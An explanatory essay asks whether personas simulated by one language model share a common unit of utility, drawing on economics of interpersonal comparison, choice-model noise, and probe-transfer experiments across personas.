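# Does a shared language model give its simulated personas a common utility scale?

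## What does the argument claim?

Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone can compare the strength of one person's preference with the strength of another's. The shared-model argument claims that this difficulty disappears, or at least shrinks, when a single large language model simulates everyone concerned, because the same model then produces all of their preferences. A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a short description of a real or invented person, it can answer questions about preferences as that person might, so one model can supply stated preferences for thousands of people.

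### One network, many characters

The program is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in two stages. During pre-training, the network predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection of books, articles, code and conversations, and developers adjust the weights to reduce its errors. During post-training, they adjust the weights again so that the network responds helpfully to users. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use. A different question changes the input and the intermediate results of the calculation, which are called activations.

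Predicting what people write requires some model of people. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a network has to track what each of them wants. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a network learns to simulate "personas". On their account, the helpful AI assistant that users normally talk to is another persona, the Assistant, which post-training has refined. They think it sensible to talk about David's goals, or the Assistant's, but are much warier of attributing goals to the network itself.

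In the broad sense, a persona is any character that a language model simulates, whether it comes from a prompt (the text given to the model) or from further training. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reserves the word for characters with a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that an observer could identify again, and says that many characters a model can play may not qualify. The shared-model argument needs only the broad sense, because a few lines of description are enough to get answers from a character.

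Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measure a model's preferences by showing it two outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's", and asking which it would prefer. They accept only the letter A or B. To measure a persona's preferences, they add a line before the question, such as "You are Joe Biden." They repeat each question and swap the order of the options, because a nearly indifferent model sometimes picks the same letter regardless of the order. They estimate a probability from how often the model chooses one outcome over another, then use many such probabilities to fit a number for each outcome, called its utility.

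The same network can produce very different utilities for different personas. When Mazeika and colleagues simulated American politicians, the utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and at 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump. An elicited intensity is a number for how strongly a persona prefers one option to another. An experimenter could get this number from the persona's repeated choices, or by asking it to rate the options or to say what it would give up to get one of them.

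### An assembly that counts votes

Mazeika and colleagues also used a group of personas to simulate a citizen assembly, a body of ordinary people picked by lot to consider contested public questions. They had found political bias in the models' preferences and wanted to retrain a model toward the assembly's preferences. They took the citizens' profiles from the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey, including age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state of residence, and randomly assigned each citizen a party, Democrat or Republican. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, then answered as each citizen.

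Six citizens voted on each question. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 10,196 questions to match the share of votes, so if four of the six chose A, they trained it to choose A with probability 4/6. On questions held back from training, the smaller model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 per cent before training to 90.6 per cent afterwards.

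The vote doesn't require comparing how strong the citizens' preferences are. A citizen who leans very slightly toward A and a citizen who dreads B each add one vote for A. Mazeika and colleagues say that the vote shares capture nuances in the assembly's utilities. In a sense they do, but the shares reflect only how many citizens lean each way, not how strongly.

A problem arises if the designer averages the strengths of citizens' preferences instead of counting votes. Suppose four citizens mildly favour A, with an elicited intensity of 1 each, and two strongly favour B, with 5 each. A wins the vote by four to two, but B wins on total strength by ten to four, so the designer would train the model towards B instead of A. Those totals are meaningful only if a point represents the same strength of preference for every citizen. If the two B supporters' numbers are five times too high on the scale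 the other four use, their corrected total is 2 and A wins.

The designer needs a common unit, so that a utility difference of one means the same strength of preference for every persona. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) define comparability as sharing such a unit. The personas don't need to share a zero point, because the sum uses only each persona's difference in utility between A and B.

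### The old doubt about separate minds

People seem to make such comparisons all the time. Rossi (2006), in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, discusses an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in which two children must choose between a can of clam chowder and a can of tomato soup. Adam loves clams and finds tomatoes repulsive. Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and indifferent to clam chowder. A vote would end in a tie, but they agree on the chowder because both accept that Adam's preference is stronger.

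It is surprisingly hard to justify comparing the strength of different people's feelings, and the economist William Stanley Jevons thought that nothing justified it. In an 1871 passage reprinted in *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability* (Narens and Luce, 1983), he supposed that one mind might be "a thousand times" more susceptible than another. If everything a person felt were stronger in the same proportion, that person would still weigh one thing against another exactly as before, and nobody could discover the difference. Jevons concluded that "no common denominator of feeling seems to be possible". Lionel Robbins, a later economist, had the same doubt because "introspection does not enable A to measure what is going on in B's mind".

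*Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good* (Coakley 2015) quotes that line from Robbins and identifies the assumption behind it, which is that one person can compare two possible futures because a single mind surveys both, but two people share no such mind. Coakley rejects the sceptical conclusion, arguing that evidence about individuals can still justify beliefs about the overall good. Still, the assumption explains why the shared-model argument is attractive, since a network that plays both Adam and Eve seems to be the single mind that two people lack.

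Some economists, such as I. M. D. Little, never accepted the doubt. Little replied that anyone who treats a man's behaviour as evidence that he has a mind can also use it to judge whether he is happy or miserable, and that this judgement already compares him with other people. Narens and Luce grant that people who know each other well come to agree about whose preference is stronger, but they show that this agreement could arise without a common unit. In the soup example, Adam could pick an arbitrary scale for Eve's utilities, use it to work out who feels more strongly in every case, and tell Eve the results. Eve could accept his verdicts and assign Adam utilities that fit them, and the two would then agree about every case. If Adam had picked a different scale, they could have reached different verdicts and still agreed completely.

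Suppose a network plays two personas, Adam and then Eve, and both times names Adam as the one with the stronger preference. The matching answers could be a measurement of the two preferences, or they could equally come from a convention about such cases that the network picked up from its training text. An experimenter who saw only the answers could not tell which.

### The argument in steps

No published author appears to have made the argument about personas from start to finish. Stated in full, as a reconstruction, it runs:

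1. One network, with one set of weights, produces every persona.
2. The network computes how good an option is for the active persona by one mechanism, whichever persona is active.
3. Whatever one mechanism outputs is in one unit.
4. So the elicited intensities of different personas are comparable.

The argument is appealing because a shared model seems to work like a kitchen scale. When people weigh flour and then sugar on the same scale, they take for granted that a gram of one is as heavy as a gram of the other.

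The conclusion has a strong and a weak version. On the strong version, the personas' numbers can be added without conversion, so the designer of the assembly may replace vote shares with average intensities. On the weak version, comparing personas is easier than comparing humans, but there is still some uncertainty about how to convert one persona's numbers into another's.

The weak version would still be useful. In the example of the six citizens, let *k* be the worth of one of the B supporters' points on the scale used by the other four. B wins if 10*k* is greater than 4, which means *k* is above 0.4. The strong version fixes *k* at exactly 1, so B wins. A weak version that could only place *k* between one half and two would also make B the winner. But if the two B supporters had each reported an intensity of 3, B would win only if *k* were above two thirds. That value is inside the range,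 so the weak version could not determine the winner. If *k* could be as large as a thousand or as small as a thousandth, as Jevons feared, the winner would be unknown in both cases.

Both versions resemble arguments about humans. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested in 1995 that natural selection has made people "hyper-similar", which would help to explain how one person could judge the strength of another's preferences by simulating them. *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered* assesses Goldman's case that such simulation is reliable, and concludes that a solution may be possible under certain conditions. Schulz (2025), in *Intraspecific economics*, sets out the evolutionary reasoning more carefully. Human livers work in much the same way because selection favours one way of working and because all humans share ancestors. Wanting also has a function, which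 is to get people to obtain what they want, so one might expect its scale to be the same in everyone even though people want different things. The strong version is close to this argument, with a shared network in place of a shared species. Schulz does not find the reasoning compelling as it stands, because cultural learning shapes so much of how human minds develop, but thinks that a revised account which includes culture and technology supports comparison in some cases.

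The weak version has a closer match in a forum post, *increasingly vague interpersonal welfare comparisons*. It proposes that the more alike two brains are in how they realise their states, the narrower the range of reasonable comparisons between them. For functionally identical brains, the comparison is exact. Each difference widens the range. For example, if one change adds between 1 and 4 units of unpleasantness and the next removes between 1 and 3, the net effect is anywhere from −2 to +3. The post is about brains, and it is unclear how far apart two personas would be on its measure. They share all their weights, which suggests that they are very close, but their activations differ, and if a persona's preferences are in its activations, the distance could be considerable.

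Some steps of the argument are more secure than others. When prompts create the personas, one network produces all of them by construction. In the assembly, for example, one Llama model answered for all the citizens. This is only roughly true of personas that developers make by further training, because the training changes the network's weights.

Experiments can investigate whether the network values options by one mechanism for all personas (step 2), and several findings suggest that it does. Marks and colleagues report that language models represent the Assistant with the same internal representations that they use for other characters. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compared two characters built on one model, one sceptical and one warm and earnest. Both gave the same core advice, to which the sceptic only added contingency plans. This is suggestive, but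 two advisers can recommend the same thing while caring about it to very different degrees. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked inside two networks and found that some preference information carries over from one persona to another, though not by exactly the same mechanism. So the first question is how much of their internal valuation different personas share.

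Even if the personas share the whole network, that alone doesn't establish that they share a unit of utility. The argument needs the further premise that one shared network implies one shared unit (step 3). This premise plays the same role as the similarity postulate of John Harsanyi, an economist who defended comparisons between people. His postulate assumes that people react to the same situation in much the same way, once differences in taste, upbringing and the like are allowed for. Comparing the two should show whether a shared network is a better reason for assuming a common unit than a shared human nature.

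The final step also moves from premises about quantities inside the network to a conclusion about numbers that an experimenter collects from answers. The unit of those numbers matters because rescaling a persona's utilities doesn't change the preferences they represent. If the answers don't preserve the unit, an experimenter might try to recover it from a signal inside the network. Since many personas imitate people, the network may also have learned to reproduce each person's own scale along with that person's opinions. If so, the differences between people that worried Jevons would reappear among the personas.

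## In what unit are a persona's elicited preferences measured?

Many different sets of numbers can represent the same preferences. Suppose a town can use a plot of land for a car park, a library or a park, and a persona's utilities for the three are 0, 6 and 10. Multiplying each number by 5 and adding 20 gives 20, 50 and 70. The park still comes first and the car park last, and moving from the car park to the library is still worth one and a half times as much as moving from the library to the park. Both sets of numbers represent the same preferences, so neither is more correct.

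Such a change is a positive affine transformation. It replaces every utility *u* with *au* + *b*, where *a* is any positive number and *b* is any number. Changing *a* changes the size of the unit, and changing *b* moves the zero.

If a persona only ever chooses between outcomes that are certain, and always chooses the same way, any numbers in the right order will represent its preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues note. The gaps between the numbers are meaningful only if the experimenter has richer evidence, such as choices between gambles or a record of how often the persona picks each option. Even with that evidence, *a* and *b* can still be chosen freely for each persona.

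### Why the unit matters and the zero doesn't

*Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) distinguishes comparing utility differences from comparing utility levels. Deciding which friend would gain most from a spare concert ticket means comparing differences, while finding the worst-off person in order to help them means comparing levels. Utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's utility, needs only the differences, so it requires a common unit but not a common zero. If one persona's utilities for the park and the library both rise by 100, the total for each option rises by 100 and the winner stays the same.

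But changing one persona's unit can change the winner. Suppose that for three personas, the utility of the park minus the utility of the library is +3, −1 and −1. These differences sum to +1, so the park wins. If we halve all of the first persona's utilities, it still prefers the park and would still accept and refuse the same gambles. But the differences are now +1.5, −1 and −1, so the library wins by 0.5. The personas' preferences don't determine which of the two scales is right for the first persona.

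### Paired choices measure preferences against noise

A persona doesn't always make the same choice, and this inconsistency looks like a way to measure the unit of its preferences. If one persona picks the park 88 times in 100 and another picks it 73 times, the first seems to prefer it more strongly.

The Bradley-Terry model turns this idea into a formula. If *d* is the utility of the park minus the utility of the library, then

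P(park over library) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

Solving for *d* gives the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing the park divided by the probability of choosing the library. A choice rate of 50% is a log-odds of 0, 73% is about 1 and 88% is about 2. The model now seems to have a unit, because halving a persona's utilities would change its predicted choices. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) counts this sensitivity to scale as a limitation of the model, because multiplying all utilities by ten keeps their order but greatly changes the predicted probabilities. For example, a gap of 1 predicts a choice rate of 73%, and a gap of 10 predicts near certainty.

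However, the formula contains a hidden assumption about how noisy the choices are. With the noise written in as a number *s*, the exponent becomes −*d*/*s*, and the standard formula simply sets *s* to 1. The choice rate depends only on the ratio of the two, so a persona that is twice as noisy hides a difference that is twice as large:

| Persona | Utility difference | Noise | Log-odds | Picks the park |
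|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 1 | 73% |

An experimenter sees only the last column. There, the first two personas look identical even though the second's preference is twice as strong, and the third looks different from the first despite having an equally strong preference. The experimenter can work out the log-odds from the last column, but not the two columns before.

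Mazeika and colleagues use a related model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In a Thurstonian model, an option's utility varies from one occasion to the next. It follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the persona picks whichever option happens to be higher at the time. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

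where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. *A simple model of choice* (2019) works through a case with means of 53 and 51 and standard deviations of 1. The first option wins 92% of the time, exactly as it would with means of 3 and 1, so the zero again makes no difference. If the standard deviations double, the rate falls to 76%. If the gap between the means doubles as well, it returns to 92%.

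The Thurstonian model also allows some options to be noisier than others for the same persona. A choice rate of 92% could therefore come from a small gap between two options with steady utilities or a large gap between two with erratic ones. The researcher can estimate which options are noisier, but not the absolute size of the gaps or the noise, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

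Statisticians have long known this and handle it by convention. *The BCHOICE Procedure*, SAS's documentation for a statistical program, explicitly expresses estimated effects on utility relative to the standard deviation of the noise. The textbook chapter *Multiple Choice* explains that analysts typically fix the size of the noise themselves, and concludes that the scale of the resulting coefficients "has no interpretive meaning". This is harmless when an analyst studies one chooser, because every number is multiplied by the same factor, but it matters when the analyst adds numbers from several choosers, whose factors may differ.

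Gilg and colleagues fitted a separate Thurstonian model to each of seven personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and the default Assistant, using the same 6,000 tasks. Before comparing how much the personas liked different topics, they standardised the utilities within each persona, subtracting that persona's average and dividing by its standard deviation. They say this is necessary because each fit is "identifiable only up to an affine transform".

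Standardising is sensible for comparing the shapes of the personas' preferences, which was its purpose here, but it can't reveal a common unit because it gives every persona the same spread of utilities. Suppose a passionate persona and a placid one rank all the tasks in the same order with the same relative gaps. Their standardised utilities would be identical, so a designer who added them up would give both personas equal influence. Someone might defend that as fair, but the designer would be deciding how much each persona should count rather than measuring how much each one cares.

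Correlations don't measure differences in scale either. The correlation between the simulated Sanders and the simulated Ocasio-Cortez would still be 0.98 if one of them cared ten times as much about everything.

### One output function, one temperature

The shared-model argument is strongest when it comes to noise, because part of the noise in personas' choices is known exactly, while nobody knows how large the noise in human choices is.

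When a network answers a question with A or B, it first computes a score for each letter. A fixed formula, the same for every persona, then converts the scores into probabilities. If A and B are the only possible answers, the formula amounts to

log-odds of A = (score of A − score of B) / *T*

where *T* is the sampling temperature, a setting that the experimenter chooses. A program then draws a letter at random with those probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues asked most of their questions ten times each at a temperature of 1.0. At that setting, a choice rate of 88% always comes from a score difference of 2, whether the network is simulating Sanders or Trump. It looks as though the noise in the table must be 1 in every row, which would make log-odds a common unit.

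Some economists would find such a unit useful. In 1881, Francis Edgeworth proposed treating the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice as equal for everybody. Psychologists call the smallest change a person can notice a just noticeable difference, and usually define it as the smallest change that the person detects 75% of the time. In *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) give Edgeworth's proposal a modern basis. They start from the fact that people can't tell very similar options apart, such as two cups of coffee that differ by a grain of sugar. They then assume that if a change affects only one person, society should prefer it exactly when that person noticeably prefers it. From this they prove that society should add up people's utilities after dividing each person's by that person's just noticeable difference, which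 doesn't require comparing people's levels of utility. Strictly, the proof covers options that are a whole number of noticeable steps apart.

A choice rate of 75% is a log-odds of about 1.1. So if every persona follows the Bradley-Terry formula, adding log-odds is the same as counting just noticeable differences, apart from a constant factor. A designer who averaged log-odds across an assembly of personas would follow Edgeworth's rule.

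But Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that the rule can give odd results. Suppose a connoisseur and a novice are to share two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary. The connoisseur notices more steps of quality between the bottles, so the rule gives the connoisseur the better one. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the novice could learn to appreciate good wine, and that a model covering several periods would take this into account. That answers the worry about fairness but not the one about measurement, because the novice might long for the good bottle and still be bad at telling it from the other. Likewise, a persona described as a discerning expert might choose more consistently than one described as scatterbrained, yet care no more about the result.

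A shared temperature doesn't put personas' preferences in a common unit, because it only rescales score differences in the last step of the calculation. Those differences depend on everything the network computed earlier, including the effect of the persona's description. If the network turns the same strength of preference into a score difference of 2 for a decisive persona and 1 for a hesitant one, their log-odds are in different units.

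The wording of the prompt could easily have such an effect. In the simulated citizen assembly, Mazeika and colleagues told Democratic citizens not to assume far-left ideologies and Republican citizens not to assume moderate ones, so the Republican citizens might choose more decisively on partisan questions. Their choice rates would look the same whether they had stronger preferences or only expressed them more firmly. This difference in decisiveness would often be harmless in an assembly that counts votes, but it would directly affect an average of log-odds.

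The unit also depends on the sampling temperature, which the experimenter sets. Raising it from 1 to 2 halves every log-odds, so the persona that picked the park 88% of the time would pick it 73% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues tested different temperatures and found that the fitted average utilities correlated above 0.99. This is good evidence that the relative positions of the outcomes are stable, but not that the unit is, because the correlation would be the same if every utility had halved. An experimenter can avoid this problem by using one temperature for all personas.

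Swapping the order of the options and averaging the choice rates causes another distortion, which is harder to spot. Suppose a persona's preference for the park is worth a score difference of 2, and the network also adds 3 to whichever option is labelled A. The persona then picks the park 99% of the time when it is A (log-odds of 5) and 27% of the time when it is B (log-odds of −1). The average is 63%, a log-odds of about 0.5. A persona with the same preference and no bias towards A would pick the park 88% of the time, a log-odds of 2. Averaging has removed the bias but shrunk the preference to about a quarter of its size. The experimenter could avoid this by averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities, since 5 and −1 average to 2. But ten answers per question are too few for that, because a choice rate of 99% will usually appear as ten out of ten, which has no finite log-odds. It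 would be better to read the probabilities directly from the network.

An independent check on log-odds would help, such as how hard a persona will work for an outcome. People tend to work harder for things they want badly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for this tendency in seven language models, without simulating other personas. They fitted Thurstonian utilities to each model's choices, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would bring about some outcome if the model's entry won.

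The models did no better work for outcomes they had ranked highly than for outcomes they had ranked low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the entry written for the high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of doing better, since an explicit request for effort produced the preferred entry 76.8% of the time. The utilities therefore predicted the models' other choices very well but had no detectable effect on the quality of their work. This means that effort, at least in these tasks, can't be used to check whether two personas' log-odds represent equally strong preferences. The utilities may still be meaningful, since a model might have preferences without responding to incentives.

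### Indifferent, or just thinly described?

A more basic problem is that choice rates may not reflect strength of preference. When a persona picks the park over the library half the time, it may be indifferent between them, or the network may have too little information about who the persona is.

In the simulated assembly, for example, each citizen's profile contained only a few facts. A profile might describe a 52-year-old married electrician from Ohio, who is asked whether the town should build a park or a library. Some people who fit this description love parks and others love libraries. A network that has learned to predict their answers might give each option 50%, even if almost none of them are indifferent.

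The effect is large even when the group isn't evenly split. Suppose 80% of the people who fit a profile prefer the park with a log-odds of 4, and 20% prefer the library just as strongly. Each person would choose their preferred place about 98% of the time. A network that reproduced the mixture would pick the park 79% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1.3. That is far weaker than any individual's preference, and weaker than the group's average preference for the park, 2.4. A persona with a detailed biography and a mild preference of 1.3 would pick the park equally often.

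This would bias an average of log-odds toward well-known or richly described personas, because the network has more information about them. The network's training data contains a lot about Joe Biden and very little about any particular electrician in Ohio, so the simulated Biden's answers would tend to be more consistent and have more influence on the average. Argenziano and Gilboa's defence of noise as a unit doesn't cover this case, because their noise comes from a person's own limited ability to tell two options apart, while the noise here comes from the persona's description.

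Researchers who train language models on human feedback face a similar problem with real people. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) model a population in which each user chooses according to a Bradley-Terry formula with their own utilities. They make users comparable by assuming that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses with the same consistency, β (a larger β means less noise). If one user made the same choices many times, the formula would recover that user's utilities, except for the zero point. It doesn't recover the average utility of a mixture of users, because choice rates don't rise in proportion to utility. If each user answers only one question, then for some populations no method can reliably find the option with the highest average utility. With β at 5, the best method could achieve as little as 40% of the highest average utility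 available.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that fitting one Bradley-Terry model to everybody treats real disagreement between users as noise around a shared ranking. It proposes getting repeated comparisons from the same user, but this is less useful for a thinly described persona. If the experimenter starts a new conversation each time, ten answers from the electrician are more like one answer from each of ten electricians than ten answers from the same one.

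Mazeika and colleagues have evidence that some near-even choices show real indifference. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option was labelled A, so averaging over both orders gave an even split. It consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. The researchers also found that treating such cases as even splits made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. This evidence is convincing for GPT-4o's default persona but less informative about the electrician, for whom an even split might be the best prediction even if no real electrician were indifferent.

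The car example does suggest a test. If a persona is indifferent, a small improvement to one option should switch nearly all of its answers to that option. If the profile covers many people with strong and opposite preferences, a small improvement will change few answers, and the choice rate will rise slowly as the improvement grows. An experimenter could also add details to the profile, such as that the electrician goes fishing every weekend or coaches a reading group. An even split that comes from missing information should then become uneven. Neither test is conclusive, because an erratic persona would also respond slowly to improvements, and the added details might change the persona's preferences instead of revealing them.

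### Ratings and lotteries

Instead of inferring strength from choices, an experimenter could ask each persona to rate the park and the library from 1 to 10. The unit is then one point on the rating scale, as that persona uses it. An effusive persona may give a 10 to anything pleasant, while a reserved one saves it for once-in-a-lifetime events. The same number can therefore express different strengths of preference in different personas, and the step from 9 to 10 may not be as large as the step from 5 to 6. Ratings can also fall outside the scale. When Gilg and colleagues altered a network's activations to change its preferences, the model's stated willingness to do a task ranged from 0 to 12 on a scale of 1 to 10.

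The shared output function helps less with comparing personas' ratings than with comparing their choices. The network produces the number 8 in the same way for every persona, but this only means that the personas share a vocabulary. Like two people who both speak English, they can still disagree about what deserves an 8.

Ratings can, however, separate uncertainty from indifference. If the electrician gives the park a 5 every time, the profile seems to describe someone lukewarm. If the ratings jump between 1 and 10, it probably covers people who disagree. Ratings also give more accurate averages. In the earlier example, if the 80% who love the park reported a difference of +4 and the other 20% reported −4, the mean would be 2.4, which is the correct average for the group, whereas paired choices gave 1.3. Both advantages depend on the network's answers varying as real people's would. If the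 network responds to a vague profile with a 5 every time, a lukewarm person and a divided group look the same again.

Lotteries are the traditional way to measure utility differences within one person. An experimenter offers a persona a choice between the library for certain and a gamble that yields either the park, which it likes most, or the car park, which it likes least. If the persona is indifferent when the gamble has a 60% chance of the park, the library's utility is 60% of the way from the car park's to the park's. The utilities of 0, 6 and 10 at the start of the section fit this result, and so do 20, 50 and 70. Harsanyi shows that such choices give comparisons of differences a clear meaning. The move from A to A′ matters more to a person than the move from B to B′ exactly when the person would prefer an even gamble between A′ and B to an even gamble between A and B′.

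Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In larger, more capable models, a lottery's utility was closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes, as this method requires. This supports treating the gaps between one model's utilities as meaningful. It doesn't show whether utilities can be compared between personas, because multiplying all of a persona's utilities by ten multiplies both the lottery's utility and the average by ten.

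The unit in a lottery is the distance between the best and worst outcomes on offer. One persona may think the car park would ruin the neighbourhood, while another barely cares what the town builds. If both are indifferent between a middle option and a 60% chance of their best outcome (with the worst outcome otherwise), they get the same utilities. Measuring in money has a similar flaw, because $1,000 means more to a citizen whose profile lists a household income of $20,000 than to one whose profile lists $400,000. Answers about gambles also depend on attitudes to risk. Harsanyi mentions but rejects the objection that utilities measured this way merely express how people feel about gambling. Two personas that care equally about the library might give different answers because the prompt describes one of them as cautious.

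A thin profile can also leave a persona without a single point of indifference. If half the people who fit the profile would be indifferent at 20% and the other half at 90%, the persona will choose the gamble about half the time at every probability in between. It will therefore appear indifferent across that whole range, and the midpoint would describe none of these people.

Noise is less of a problem for lotteries than for paired choices. The experimenter looks only for the point where the persona picks each option half the time, which is where the two scores are equal. Dividing a score difference of zero by any temperature still gives zero, so neither the temperature nor the persona's decisiveness moves that point. However, the noise was the one quantity that the shared output function supplied in the same form for every persona. A designer who uses lotteries therefore measures each persona's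 preferences more cleanly but has to find a common unit somewhere else.

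## Do different personas use the same internal valuation?

The shared-model argument depends on the network using one mechanism to work out how good an option is, whichever persona is active. Personas don't all want the same things, as the simulated Sanders and Trump showed, but they could still share a way of calculating value. A spreadsheet that adds up shopping bills uses the same formula for every customer, although each customer enters different items. Similarly, a network might use the same calculation to combine an option's features with the active persona's tastes, and represent the result in the same form for every persona.

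If different personas use the same internal valuation, a formula that extracts it from the model's activations for one persona should also work for another. Researchers can test this by training such a formula, called a probe, on one persona and trying it on the other.

### Trying one persona's probe on another

Gilg and colleagues ran the most direct version of this test, mainly on Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google. They fitted utilities for 6,000 tasks from five public collections, which include real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They recorded which of two tasks the model chose to do, as well as the network's activations as it finished reading each task.

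The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to give the task a score. Gilg and colleagues used 5,000 of the tasks to find weights that brought the scores close to the fitted utilities, and kept the other 1,000 for testing. For the Assistant, scores and utilities on unseen tasks correlated at about 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. They also trained a probe for the Assistant on Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger model from Alibaba, but compared the full set of personas only on Gemma.

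A probe can predict choices without detecting anything like a valuation. If the Assistant likes mathematics, the probe could just be detecting whether a task is mathematical. To check, the researchers wrote ten-sentence biographies that differed in a single sentence, such as whether the character was fascinated by talks on AI or found them painfully dull. A probe that only detected subject matter would miss the change, because the tasks stayed the same. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and in 26 of 28 on Qwen, which is good evidence that the probe tracks what the active character wants.

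The main test required personas with very different preferences, so the researchers measured the choices of 15 characters and picked six from groups that chose differently. These were a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI character called Aura who believes it has experiences, and Damien Kross, an evil character who enjoys other people's suffering. The Assistant was the seventh persona. Utilities correlated at 0.51 for the most similar pair, the mathematician and the strategist, and at −0.27 for the least similar pair, the slacker and Damien Kross.

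Gilg and colleagues then trained a probe on each persona, applied it to the activations of the other six, and compared its scores with each of those personas' own utilities. Their baseline was the correlation between the training persona's utilities and the test persona's, because a probe that had learned only the training persona's preferences would do about that well.

All 42 combinations beat the baseline. The average correlation was about 0.44, and it hardly changed when the activations came from different depths in the network. When the Assistant's probe was applied to the evil persona, its scores correlated with that persona's utilities at 0.243, even though the two personas' preferences are weakly opposed (their utilities correlate at −0.146).

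The probe's correlation with the evil persona's utilities, 0.243, is clearly positive, which a probe that was just a noisy measure of the Assistant's preferences couldn't achieve. Beating the baseline of −0.146 would not be impressive by itself, because random scores would do so with a correlation of about zero. However, the probe's scores account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the evil persona's utilities.

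The result for this persona also seems to depend on the details of the method. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the same project, reports −0.16 for an Assistant probe on the same character. But a probe trained on a different villain, who enjoys chaos and manipulation, reached 0.68. These results suggest that another persona's probe can pick up the evil persona's valuations, but that the Assistant's probe picks them up poorly.

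### A probe keeps some of its own persona's tastes

A probe's scores depend a lot on which persona it was trained on, which wouldn't happen if the personas shared one valuation mechanism and the probes captured it perfectly. For the 30 combinations that left out the Assistant, the scores correlated on average at 0.43 with the utilities of the persona they were supposed to predict, and at 0.67 with the utilities of the persona the probe was trained on. So if a probe is trained on the mathematician and applied to the slacker, its scores will tend to match the mathematician's preferences more closely than the slacker's.

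The simplest explanation is that each probe detects a mixture of what the active persona wants and what kinds of task the original persona liked. The information about the active persona's wants transfers to other personas, while the information about the original persona's tastes stays the same when the persona changes.

The differences between probes fit this explanation. Of all the probes, the slacker's was the best at predicting its own persona and the worst at predicting the others, while the contrarian's was the reverse. Gilg and colleagues don't explain this pattern, but a plausible reason is that the slacker's choices are easier to predict with a shortcut. The slacker wants whatever takes the least effort, so its probe can do well by detecting how long and difficult a task is, which is useless for predicting the evil persona. The contrarian wants whatever other people wouldn't choose,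 which is harder to detect with a shortcut, so its probe may have to rely more on a general signal of value.

Training on several personas should then help, because a shortcut that works for one persona will fail for another. With 2,000 training tasks in total, the average correlation for a persona left out of training rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four. This is probably the best evidence for a shared component, since the extra personas added variety without adding data. However, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* gives the same two figures for an earlier set of personas. That set included a practical man from Iowa and a devotee of beauty, whose utilities the Assistant's probe already predicted with correlations of 0.74 and 0.73. The figures might be lower for a set as varied as the later seven.

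Gilg and colleagues found no sign that all the personas share the Assistant's preferences underneath. If they did, probe scores would lean toward the Assistant's preferences whichever persona the probe was trained on. To test this, they removed the influence of both the training persona and the target persona from the scores, then compared what was left with the other personas' utilities. It was closest to the mathematician's, with the Assistant's second, about level with Aura's and the strategist's.

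There doesn't seem to be an Assistant underneath every persona, which both helps and weakens the shared-model argument. If each persona's strength of preference were really the Assistant's, comparisons between personas would be poor ones. But a shared Assistant would also have given experimenters a fixed point of reference.

In an earlier abstract, Gilg and colleagues called the preference representation "largely shared across personas". In the October 2026 version, they wrote that "some preference information transfers", which describes these results better.

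### Probes with different weights can still agree

The probes' weights seem to be even stronger evidence against sharing. A probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and the cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Across the seven personas, the average cosine was only 0.09. The highest was 0.31, between the strategist and the mathematician, and the slacker's direction was nearly at right angles to all the others.

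But two probes can have a cosine of zero and still make identical predictions. Suppose a network has just two activations, which are always equal, such as both 3 for one task and both 7 for another. A probe with weights (1, 0) uses only the first activation, and a probe with weights (0, 1) uses only the second. The cosine between the probes is zero, yet both score the first task 3 and the second task 7.

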